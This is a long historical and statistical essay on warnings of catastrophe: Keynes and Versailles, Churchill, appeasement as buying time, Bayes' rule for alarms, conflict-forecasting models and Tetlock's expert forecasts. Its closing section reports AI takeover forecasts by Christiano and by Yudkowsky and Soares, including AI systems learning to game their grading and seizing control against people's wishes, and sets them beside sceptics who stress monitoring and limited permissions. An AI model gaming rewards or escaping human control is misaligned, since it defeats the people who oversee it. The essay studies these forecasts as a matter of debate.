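On 10 February 1920 Senator William Borah read long extracts from Keynes's *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* to the Senate, and the next month the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Clemenceau had given up his demand for a permanent hold on the Rhine in return for an American and British promise to defend France. The rejection ended the American promise, and the British one lapsed with it.

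Mantoux argued that the book created a "guilt-complex" in Britain. People who believed the treaty was monstrous could see each German breach of it, including the march into the Rhineland and the demand for the Sudetenland, as the correction of an injustice. On 17 March 1939, two days after German troops entered Prague, Chamberlain was still defending Munich as an attempt to deal with a problem that had existed since Versailles.

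Keynes's *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* also made Germany look weak by estimating that it could pay no more than about £100 million a year in reparations. Readers who accepted this found it hard to imagine that Germany could afford an army able to defeat Britain and France. Sir Robert Ensor, the historian who had taken *Mein Kampf* seriously, wrote in his introduction to Mantoux's book that Hitler spent more on arms each year than the sums Keynes had thought Germany could not pay.

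The dates weaken the American part of the charge. The Senate first voted the treaty down on 19 November 1919, before the book was published in either country. In March 1920 the treaty fell seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed, partly because Wilson had told his supporters to reject a version with his opponents' reservations. Mantoux himself quotes the South African statesman Jan Smuts, who had encouraged Keynes to write, as saying that Wilson "was already going down in America". Borah found the extracts useful, but he had opposed the treaty long before he read them.

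British unease about the treaty did not begin with Keynes either. Sharp (2012), in *If I Had to Go to Paris Again*, describes disquiet among the delegates at the treaty's harshness before the conference ended, and quotes Lloyd George's later remark that he would conclude "quite a different treaty" if he could start again. The Reviews in History review of the historian Antony Lentin's *Lloyd George and the Lost Peace* also describes disapproval growing inside the British delegation in 1919. Mantoux partly conceded the point, writing that ideas achieve little unless they fit existing moods and interests, and that Keynes's success was therefore "no accident".

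Mantoux reports that French readers received the book with "stupefied indignation", so if the British guilt-complex was decisive, France should have enforced the treaty more firmly. It sent troops into the Ruhr in 1923 to collect reparations, but it did not use force in the Rhineland in 1936, when General Gamelin, the head of the French army, told ministers that he could not drive the Germans out without a large mobilisation. Mantoux argued that French leaders had learned to fear British and American disapproval, and quoted Foch in 1922 refusing to march on Berlin partly for that reason. But the French army's caution would have been enough to prevent action in 1936, regardless of the book's influence in Britain.

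Other critics deny that the treaty should have been enforced. Equitable Growth's *Refereeing Mantoux-Keynes on the Treaty of Versailles* concedes that Germany could have paid, but only if France had let its currency rise and its export industries shrink. If the mark had to fall instead, each shipment of goods might have left Germany deeper in debt. It also argues that collecting the money was not worth the damage if one valued a stable, democratic Germany.

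Keynes and one of Mantoux's first admirers agreed that the Allies had not enforced the treaty, but they drew opposite lessons from this. Keynes wrote in 1922 that many of the dangers he had described had passed because hardly anything in the treaties had been carried out beyond the clauses on frontiers and disarmament (Cox, 2019, *Introduction from Michael Cox*). The Spectator (1946), praising Mantoux's "brilliant book", said the real tragedy of the settlement was the failure to carry it out.

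*J.M. Keynes and the Personal Politics of Reparations* (Schuker, 2014) shows from German records that Keynes stayed close to the Hamburg banker Carl Melchior, supported the German inflation of 1922–23 on political grounds and helped to write a German government note on reparations in June 1923. He was thus working for the outcome he recommended while the public saw him as an independent expert. According to the New Statesman (2018), the damage was done by the time he retracted parts of the book and apologised to Lloyd George.

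Keynes's *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* probably gave a respectable argument to people who already wanted to be rid of the Treaty of Versailles, and so hastened the drift away from it. Historians can't measure by how much, because the book reached every English-speaking country, leaving none for comparison. In 1938 Keynes condemned the Munich agreement as a sacrifice of British honour, and a month into the war he mocked left-wing writers who had demanded resistance to Hitler and then lost their nerve.

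### Churchill's campaign

Churchill's warnings about German rearmament reached the people who could act on them. He made them in the Commons and in newspapers, using figures that officials secretly passed him, and from 1935 he sat on a government committee on air defence research. But his listeners had heard him raise the alarm before. From 1931 to 1935 he had fought the government's plan to give Indians more self-government, broken with his party's leaders over it and predicted ruin if it went ahead. Parliament passed the plan by a large majority.

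In December 1936 Churchill was gathering support from several parties for rearmament and the League of Nations when King Edward VIII's wish to marry a divorced woman became a crisis. Churchill pleaded for delay, and on 7 December the Commons shouted him down. As a result he lost many of the allies he had just won. Earlier that year Baldwin had told a friend that he was thinking of joking in the House that fairies had given the infant Churchill imagination, eloquence and industry, but that one of them had taken away his judgment, which was why members loved to listen to him but did not take his advice.

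A minister had some reason to discount such a man's warnings. Suppose someone raises the alarm in 90 per cent of cases where a danger is real and 60 per cent of cases where it is not. His alarm multiplies the odds of real danger by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If a cautious ambassador raises it in 60 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of others, his alarm multiplies the odds by six. A minister who first thinks a danger 20 per cent likely should raise his estimate to about 27 per cent on hearing the first man and to 60 per cent on hearing the ambassador.

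This reasoning only makes sense for someone who has no better evidence. Ministers had their own intelligence reports, and Baldwin already knew about the air threat when he answered Churchill in November 1934. Churchill's positions on India and the abdication were more useful to ministers for getting the public to ignore him than as grounds for their own doubts. His exaggerated figure for the German air force in 1934 gave them a better reason to doubt him.

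He also changed less than his legend implies. The National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville* points out that just about every important figure in the government knew in the late 1930s that Britain had to spend on defence. The Defence Requirements Committee had begun work a year before his speech of November 1934, and the first air expansion came in July 1934. His speeches probably did help to bring about the larger programme of spring 1935, because they put public pressure on Baldwin to keep his promise that Britain's air force would not be weaker than Germany's. That comparison encouraged the Air Ministry to focus on the number of aircraft. Some of those it ordered, such as the slow Fairey Battle bomber, added to the total but proved almost useless in 1940.

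Churchill's warnings increased the fear of bombing. In a speech in November 1934, he said that a week or ten days of heavy raids on London would kill or maim 30,000 or 40,000 people and drive three or four million into the countryside. He wanted Britain to rearm, but Chamberlain could conclude from the same forecast that it should not fight until it had rearmed.

Churchill did not always say what to do about the dangers he predicted. On 17 January 1936 he wrote to his wife predicting Hitler's move into the Rhineland, seven weeks before it happened. The International Churchill Society (2013), which exists to honour him, admits that historians still debate what he proposed to do about it. At the time he hoped Baldwin would give him the new post of defence minister, which went to Inskip.

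Churchill's warnings may have had their largest effect after the war started. Chamberlain brought him into the government on 3 September 1939, and when Chamberlain fell in May 1940, Churchill was the senior Conservative with the least connection to appeasement. Without his speeches of the 1930s, he would have been a 65-year-old former chancellor with a record of quarrels.

### Did ministers buy time?

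If ministers understood the danger, their concessions to Hitler need explaining. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain conceded to delay a war it expected. On their account, ministers believed by the Rhineland crisis of 1936 that Germany was stronger, but that Britain's rearmament would reverse the balance by the end of the decade. Vansittart's advice that December to hold the situation until 1939 fits this account well. In a variant by the political scientist Christopher Layne, Chamberlain wanted time for Britain to become strong enough to deter Hitler and avoid war altogether.

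The other view is that Chamberlain believed in the peace he had made. Bouverie (2019), in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?*, notes that after Munich Halifax and others urged him to speed up rearmament, and he refused on the grounds that he had brought back peace. If he had made the agreement to gain a year for rearmament, he would have hurried to use it. Spending did rise by almost half in 1938–39, and the Cabinet approved more fighters in November 1938, but ministers had set much of the spending increase in motion before Munich. Chamberlain's letters to his sisters support both views. In some he wrote about the need for military strength, and in one of September 1938 he described Hitler as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

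Pischedda accepts that ministers were trying to buy time and asks why the strategy worked so badly. On an index that combines military, industrial and population figures, Germany's share of the great powers' total strength rose from 14 per cent in 1934 to 24 per cent in 1939, while Britain's rose from 9.5 to 13 per cent. Between October 1938 and September 1939 the Royal Air Force grew by 91 per cent and the German air force by 179 per cent, so the ratio of German to British aircraft rose by nearly half. French divisions on the German border outnumbered German ones by five to one in 1938 and by half that ratio a year later.

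From the autumn of 1936, intelligence staffs told British ministers that Germany was pulling ahead on land and in the air. Yet a plan of October 1937 proposed that by the summer of 1941 the Royal Air Force should have as many front-line aircraft as Germany was expected to have in late 1938. Pischedda therefore attributes the mistake to "competition neglect" rather than simple miscalculation. Competition neglect is the habit of thinking about one's own progress and forgetting that rivals are progressing too, as when film studios all release their biggest films on the same holiday weekend.

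At the Cabinet of 22 March 1938, one minister, whom the minutes do not name, questioned whether waiting would help Britain. He granted that Britain was short of aircraft and guns but asked, "Would the relative position be any better to-morrow?" In two years, he said, Germany might have the resources of eastern Europe and be able to win a long war. His colleagues replied that in two years Britain would have modern aircraft and anti-aircraft guns. Inskip did not ask the Chiefs of Staff how taking over Czechoslovakia would strengthen Germany until 16 September, and they had not finished their answer when Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement.

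Pischedda's figures leave out the improvement in Britain's air defences. In 1938 Britain had few modern fighters and an incomplete radar chain, and by 1940 it had enough of both to survive. He replies that German fighters improved too, and that hardly anyone in the Cabinet's debates on air expansion mentioned radar or the new fighters. If so, ministers had not planned on the most valuable benefit of the delay. Ripsman and Levy seem right that most ministers heard the warnings and believed much of what they heard. But ministers wishfully assumed that Germany would not keep strengthening its forces, and Chamberlain hoped for some months after Munich that the danger had passed.

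### Disbelieved, outweighed, late or perverse

Few of the warnings failed because nobody believed them, though Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin's came close. A German conservative, he travelled to London in August 1938 to say that Hitler had decided on war and that only a firm British threat could stop him. Chamberlain compared him to the Jacobites, exiles who had lobbied the French court to restore the Stuart kings, and thought much of what he said should be discounted. The table groups eight warnings by outcome.

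| Warning | Outcome | Likely course of events without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kleist, August 1938 | Largely disbelieved | The same |
| Milne on the "revisionist bloc", 1931 | Believed but outweighed, by the Depression and hopes of disarmament | The same |
| The unnamed minister, March 1938 | Believed but outweighed, by fear of bombing | The same |
| The 1934 report on the army | Acted on too late, in 1939 | Much the same, since the false alarm over the Netherlands and the fall of Prague forced the change |
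| Forecasts of mass bombing | Acted on with perverse results abroad and useful ones at home | Perhaps a firmer line in 1938, with worse-prepared cities |
| Reports of German troop movements, May 1938 | Acted on with perverse results, by provoking Hitler | Perhaps a later attack on Czechoslovakia |
| Keynes, 1919 | Acted on with perverse results, if Mantoux is right | A slower drift away from the treaty |
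| Rowe on air defence, 1934 | Acted on in time | Radar, but perhaps too late for 1940 |

Neither Rowe's warning nor the air defence part of the 1934 report fits any of the four kinds of failure. The last column is easiest to fill in for warnings that had no effect, since events would have gone the same way without them, but the entries for warnings that people acted on are all guesses.

Disbelieving a warning is also hard to separate from believing it but giving other concerns more weight, since a minister who does not want to act has a motive for doubting what he hears. Chamberlain, for example, dismissed Kleist's warning in a letter, but in the same letter he admitted that he felt uneasy and wondered whether he ought to do something after all. The government also called its ambassador home from Berlin for consultations.

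## How often warnings are right, and how often they are ignored

Historians remember Rowe, Rumbold and Kleist because the war they warned about took place, so their cases can't show how often warnings are right. To find that out, researchers also have to count false alarms and misses.

### Cases that start from a disaster

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy look for experts who foresaw a disaster but could not get anyone to act. Their cases include Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, Bernard Madoff's fraud and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They call these experts Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whom nobody believed, and list traits they tend to share, such as technical expertise and a reliance on data.

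The list would help a minister only if people who raise false alarms lacked those traits. If nine in ten of the experts who were right relied on data, and so did nine in ten of those who were wrong, the minister could not use that trait to tell them apart. The second half of the book is a fairer test because its warnings were still unresolved when it went to press. In one, the journalist Laurie Garrett warned of a pandemic, and Covid-19 arrived less than three years later. Others, such as the warning of an asteroid strike, have no deadline and could stay unresolved for centuries.

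The standard example of an ignored warning is Rwanda. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the United Nations force there, cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and an order to register Tutsi, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Headquarters told Dallaire not to seize the weapons, and the genocide began three months later. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* accepts that many people stood by, but adds that a later evaluation found the UN's structures for collecting and analysing information "poorly-developed". An organisation with such weak structures might fail to act on a good warning because it can't tell good warnings from bad ones.

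Christoph Meyer, a political scientist, noticed how often the press claims after a disaster that people in power ignored good warnings. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), he wondered whether good warnings were really so common. *Warning about War* (2019), which he wrote with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, traces the warnings that reached three governments and three international organisations before the violence in Rwanda, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

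Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) argue in their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, that earlier research counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most of the analysts' reports on the countries they studied were not presented as warnings, or were hedged so heavily that a busy reader could miss the warning. Whether a clear warning persuaded anyone depended on factors such as how hard the case was to diagnose, how much the country mattered to the government being warned, how credible the warner was and what else was competing for attention. Ministers' unwillingness to listen therefore only partly explains why warnings go unheeded.

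However, all four of these conflicts did break out, so the book can't show how often warnings are right. It is still good evidence of how officials receive them.

### Bayes' rule for warnings

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 tense situations end in catastrophe, a prior probability of 5 per cent. Warners raise the alarm in 80 per cent of the dangerous situations, which is 40 of them, and in 30 per cent of the 950 harmless ones, which is 285. A minister therefore hears 325 warnings, of which 40 are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

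(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.04 / 0.325, or about 12 per cent.

These warners identify four out of five dangers, but about seven in eight of their warnings are wrong. The figures are invented, and the table shows how the results change when one of them changes.

| Change | Prior | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% | 30% | 12% |
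| Warners catch every danger | 5% | 100% | 30% | 15% |
| Warners catch half the dangers | 5% | 50% | 30% | 8% |
| Fewer false alarms | 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Hardly any false alarms | 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| Rarer catastrophes | 1% | 80% | 30% | 3% |
| Commoner catastrophes | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The hit rate, which researchers try to measure by studying famous disasters, matters least here. Even when warners never miss a danger, only 15 per cent of their warnings are right. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and researchers who start from disasters can't measure it.

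Several warnings are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Each warning in the starting case multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Two independent warnings raise the probability from 5 per cent to 27, and three raise it to 50. If three ambassadors have all talked to the same informant, their reports count as only one warning. In January 1939 the British government could not easily tell how many separate sources had produced the reports of a planned attack on the Netherlands.

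A warning that is probably wrong may still deserve action. A precaution that is certain to work is worth taking whenever the loss it prevents, multiplied by the chance that the warning is right, is greater than the precaution's cost. If that chance is 12 per cent, the loss has to be about eight times the cost. The first radar experiments were cheap enough that Rowe's warning would have justified them even if it had been very unlikely to be right. An army for the Continent cost tens of millions, so ministers had more reason to ask how sure the warners were.

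### Newspapers, bonds and early-warning systems

Researchers can avoid selection by outcome by collecting signals from quiet years as well as from the years before wars. In *Early warning signals for war in the news*, Chadefaux (2014) built a weekly index of tension from a century of newspaper articles and compared it with the more than 200 wars recorded since 1900. Articles about conflict became much more frequent before a war, and they improved predictions more than a year ahead for wars between states and six months ahead for civil wars. Using only information available at the time, he could predict a war within the next few months with up to 85 per cent confidence.

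"Up to" matters because forecasts from the index are less certain in an ordinary tense month. In an earlier conference abstract with the same title, Chadefaux reported that the index forecast over 70 per cent of large wars and raised false alarms in 16 per cent of observations. If a country has a 1 per cent chance of a large war in the coming year, Bayes' rule with these rates puts its chance after an alarm at about 4 per cent. That is four times the usual risk, but 24 out of 25 alarms would still be false.

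Current systems do better than this, mostly where people are already fighting. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes ConflictForecast, a public website that estimates each month the risk of armed conflict in more than 170 countries. Its statistical model combines a country's history of violence with the topics in a collection of over six million news documents. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon tested the model on the years from 2010, using only earlier data for each forecast.

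The model can catch about half of all outbreaks of armed conflict in the next twelve months, and more than 80 per cent of its warnings are right. Among countries that had been at peace for more than five years, it caught about 20 per cent of outbreaks, and only about 20 per cent of its warnings were right. Even that takes considerable skill. If 2 per cent of peaceful countries enter conflict each year, a system with those results raises a false alarm for fewer than 2 of every 100 countries that stay at peace. Four in five of its warnings are still wrong because so many more countries stay at peace than enter conflict.

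A second version of the model uses only the news, so it reacts more strongly to changes in reporting. In a related test, on whether violence would reach a higher level within three months, it correctly classified 82 per cent of escalations, against 71 per cent for the full model. But it correctly classified only 52 per cent of cases in which the level did not change, against 87 per cent for the full model. There were 1,345 escalations and more than 21,000 unchanged cases, so the news-only model would catch about 150 more escalations but misclassify about 7,500 more unchanged cases.

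Mueller and colleagues do not try to predict invasions of one country by another, so their figures do not directly apply to an attack like Germany's on Poland. The nearest comparison is an outbreak of conflict after years of peace, which is the hardest case for the model to predict.

The main rival, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), also predicts too much violence in some places. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives the example of the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares on the map, and this happened in 7 squares. A newer model called ShapeFinder predicted it in 8 squares. The researchers chose this single example to promote ShapeFinder, but it illustrates a real difficulty. VIEWS largely reproduced a blurred version of the previous year's pattern of deaths.

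How accurate a system seems also depends on the score. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) gives three scores for the 2020 version of VIEWS in predicting attacks on civilians:

| Measure | Score | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.900 | A place and month with an attack gets a higher risk than one without an attack 90 per cent of the time |
| Average precision | 0.138 | Averaged over stricter and looser settings of the alarm, about 14 per cent of alarms are right |
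| Brier score | 0.003 | Almost perfect, but only because attacks are so rare |

Anyone who predicts peace nearly everywhere, like the optimist in the opening section, gets a misleadingly good Brier score. A forecast that nothing will change is hard to beat on that score, and also in competitions. In 2023 PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, invited researchers to forecast deaths in armed conflict as a range of probabilities, and teams from 13 institutions entered. In February 2025, with the forecast year more than half over, all of them were behind a benchmark that the organisers had built from each place's record of deaths.

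*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) used government bond yields to estimate how likely investors thought each war was, for all wars within and between states from 1816 to 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war and to be surprised when it broke out, and they did not get better at anticipating wars over those two centuries. The fall in Zurich bond prices in September 1939 is consistent with this finding.

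Investors who were surprised by the outbreak of war may still have judged its probability well. Suppose they put the chance of war at 20 per cent in each of a hundred crises, and war follows in twenty. Their estimates are perfectly calibrated, yet bonds will fall in all twenty wars, and a historian who looks only at those will conclude that investors underestimated the risk every time. To tell whether 20 per cent was too low, the historian must also count the eighty crises in which bonds recovered.

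### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting probability forecasts from specialists and checking them against events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people and more than 80,000 forecasts, mostly about the next one to five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that the specialists beat random guessing, but struggled to do better than experts from other fields, or than someone who merely projected the base rate of changes in leaders, policies and economic indicators. Accuracy also fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. The book is famous for showing that experts did little better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, which the 2024 paper describes as an exaggeration by reviewers.

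The book didn't test forecasts beyond about five years. Old long-range forecasts are hard to score because many were vague and, as the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out, the figures needed to check even a precise one may no longer exist. But Tetlock had also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 a few longer-range questions, which nobody could fully score until 2022. He asked how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. The countries were plausible candidates, such as Pakistan and Iran for nuclear weapons, because unlikely ones would have been too easy to predict.

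If a probability above 50 per cent counts as a warning, the published counts yield hit rates and false-alarm rates.

| Forecasters | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of warnings that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 74% | 1.9% | 77% |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 41% | 2.2% | 55% |
| Borders and secession: specialists | 37% | 1.8% | 76% |
| Borders and secession: others | 34% | 2.0% | 73% |

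Most of these warnings were right because the forecasters rarely gave one. They put the probability at zero in 65 per cent of their judgements, partly because the scale had no value between zero and 10 per cent. This caution led them to miss nearly two-thirds of the border changes.

Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they studied, because alarm helps their careers. Nuclear specialists did overestimate the spread of the bomb on average, but by less than other forecasters, and a smaller share of their warnings proved false. Specialists on borders did about as well as other forecasters, and both groups predicted too few changes. Expertise therefore helped on only one of the two subjects, and nobody in 1997 could have been sure which one it would be.

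The results rest on few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the researchers counted each of them once for every forecaster and time span. Most of the questions may also have been easy. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up on the same data, reports an AUC of 0.97 for the specialists' 25-year nuclear forecasts and suggests that this reflects a mixture of easy questions and unusually good forecasters. The experts also had an advantage because Tetlock told them which countries to think about, while Rumbold and Messersmith had to notice for themselves that something in Germany was worth reporting.

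### Asbestos, saccharin and other hazards

Warnings about products and chemicals are far more common than warnings of war. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, describes dozens of hazards for which governments acted late. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban white asbestos, the last type still in use there, until 1999. Such cases show that governments can ignore good evidence for decades. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the agency set out to learn from delay and chose mostly hazards that had proved real.

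Critics of precaution reply that for every asbestos there are many scares about harmless things. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner checked this in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They collected 88 cases that critics had cited as false alarms and found that only four were clear examples of governments regulating a risk that did not exist or was much smaller than they had feared:

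- In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped when some of them developed a rare form of paralysis.
- American law required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977 until 2000 because it had caused cancer in rats.
- Governments restricted the use of radiation to preserve food.
- After a leaf blight destroyed part of the American maize crop in 1970, officials prepared for a second epidemic, which did not follow.

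Hansen and his colleagues classed four of the 88 warnings as cases of mistaken regulation, but they did not find that the other 84 were right. Some of the 84 concerned real hazards. In others, the evidence was still unsettled or nobody had regulated the product, so the case could not count as mistaken regulation. A groundless scare that governments ignored is also a false alarm, so there were at least four false alarms among the 88.

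The 88 cases also came from critics' lists rather than from a sample of all warnings. The study shows that the critics chose poor examples, but neither it nor *Late Lessons* can show what share of warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, and someone who opposed it might have sorted the unsettled cases differently. To estimate that share, a researcher would need something like every health warning in a few newspapers in 1975, with a verdict on each fifty years later, and many of those verdicts would still be in dispute.

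### The world war that has not come

In May 1939, most Americans did not expect a European war, though one was less than four months away. Since then they have often expected a world war that has not happened. The political scientist John Mueller (not the Mueller behind ConflictForecast) has analysed some 200 American polls since 1944 on the chance of another world war. In 1945, 36 per cent expected another war within 25 years. If we read that figure as the probability of a third world war by 1970, its Brier score is 0.13, which is better than a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored but worse than a forecast of zero.

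The people who expected a war may still have had reasonable fears and been lucky that it didn't happen. The table shows how likely the 81 years of peace between the great powers' alliances since 1945 would have been at different levels of annual risk, assuming the risk stayed constant.

| Yearly risk of a world war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
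| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Luck can easily explain the result if the risk was 1 per cent a year, which is about what Richardson's list of wars would suggest. Luck can't plausibly explain it if the risk was 10 per cent a year, so anyone who thought the risk was that high for the whole period was almost certainly wrong. Someone who thought it was that high only during the Berlin and Cuban crises of the early 1960s might still have been right.

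In 1997 Tetlock asked his forecasters how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. For each period, the table shows the yearly risk that would add up to their average answer.

| Years ahead | Nuclear specialists | Yearly risk | Others | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
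| 100 | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' answers fit a fairly steady risk of about half a per cent a year. The others started with a much higher figure and did not raise it enough as the period grew longer. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, to 2022, so the specialists scored better. But this was almost inevitable, because when an event does not happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability gets the best score. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse.

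They suggest that a logarithmic score would suit catastrophes better. When an event happens, the forecaster scores −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability he gave it, and lower is again better. Someone who gave 10 per cent to a war that came scores 2.3, while someone who gave it 1 per cent scores 4.6, twice as bad. Their Brier scores are much closer, at 0.81 and 0.98.

Nuclear deterrence is the usual explanation for the long peace. If it is right, people who expected lasting hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union to end in war were right about the hostility but wrong about the war. Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant, because leaders who remembered 1939–45 already had enough reason to avoid another such war. Tetlock's data can't settle the matter. Forecasters who thought deterrence was robust were more accurate about nuclear war, but they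 had also given it lower probabilities, so they would have scored just as well if war had been avoided by luck.

Warnings of a world war may also have helped prevent one. After the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line to reduce the risk that a misunderstanding would start a war. Chadefaux raises the possibility that wars in general are less likely when people predict them.

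If governments prevent some of the wars they are warned about, those warnings will look false in any later count, and the more wars governments prevent, the less accurate the warners will seem. Suppose 100 crises would each end in war if nobody intervened. Warners spot 50 of them, and governments prevent war in 40 of those. Sixty wars follow, 10 that warners predicted and 50 that nobody did. A historian would find that the warners predicted only one war in six and that 40 of their 50 warnings were false, though all 50 were correct.

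A failed forecaster can always claim that his warning prevented the event, so the claim needs its own evidence. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase the gases out from 1987, and the worst of the predicted damage did not happen. The claim that the warning helped prevent it is strong, because atmospheric scientists can calculate what the gases would have done if production had kept rising.

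The millennium bug is a weaker case. Programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong, but little went wrong in Italy or Russia either, and both had spent much less. The repairs probably prevented some failures, and many of the other predicted failures would have been minor anyway. Nobody can make such a comparison for a third world war, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the whole world had ignored the danger.

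## AI forecasts, surveys and prices beside the interwar record

Keynes and Bainville gave neither a date nor a probability for the war they expected, while people who now warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often give both. Their gravest fear is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against people's wishes. Nothing like it has happened, so nobody can score those warnings yet. But many of the same people have also forecast how fast AI would improve, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

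### What the warners expect

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, which underlie today's AI. From 9 to 11 November 2026 he hosted three evenings of public talks in Toronto, announced in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). The speaker was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research (on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

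Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would do no better than one person trying to stop the American military. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

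He gave two more figures that month. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the first. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. If a takeover requires such an AI, the two figures imply that, should one exist within the year, the chance of a takeover in that year is about 30 per cent. And if the risk is 10 per cent in the first year and 50 per cent over three, it must average about 25 per cent a year over the other two. These calculations assume that all three figures are conditional on no slowdown, but he may have meant the 10 per cent to allow for one.

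His main worry is that companies train AI systems by rewarding high scores, so a system can learn to game the grading instead of helping people. He told Patel that no current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

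The AI Futures Project, a small research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, makes forecasts that can be checked sooner. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

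*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gives no date for the catastrophe it predicts. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the system's goals will therefore match the score only loosely, much as people evolved a taste for energy-rich food and then invented sweeteners without calories. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have reason to take the resources people live on, and people would get no second try. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which does not require tracking each molecule.

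| Forecast | Deadline | Stated chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to overthrow a government (Christiano) | November 2027 | 1 in 3 | No slowdown |
| AI takeover (Christiano) | November 2029 | About even | Development at full speed |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | End of 2027 | Likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Everyone dies (Yudkowsky and Soares) | None | Near certain | Someone builds superintelligence by present methods |

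Every row has a condition, as Keynes's forecast did, and the conditions may cause the same trouble. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. If no superhuman researcher has appeared by 2028, the forecasters and their critics could argue about whether that was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

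### What the doubters expect

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They argue that the pace depends on how quickly AI products are built and adopted, rather than on how quickly new methods are invented. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Hospitals and power companies have good reason to move even more slowly, since their mistakes can kill people.

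Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence by itself gives control. They argue that people became powerful through tools and institutions, and that AI adds to those tools. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, using methods such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions that would protect people even from a system with bad aims. They fear that governments expecting superintelligence soon would try to keep AI in a few hands, making society more fragile.

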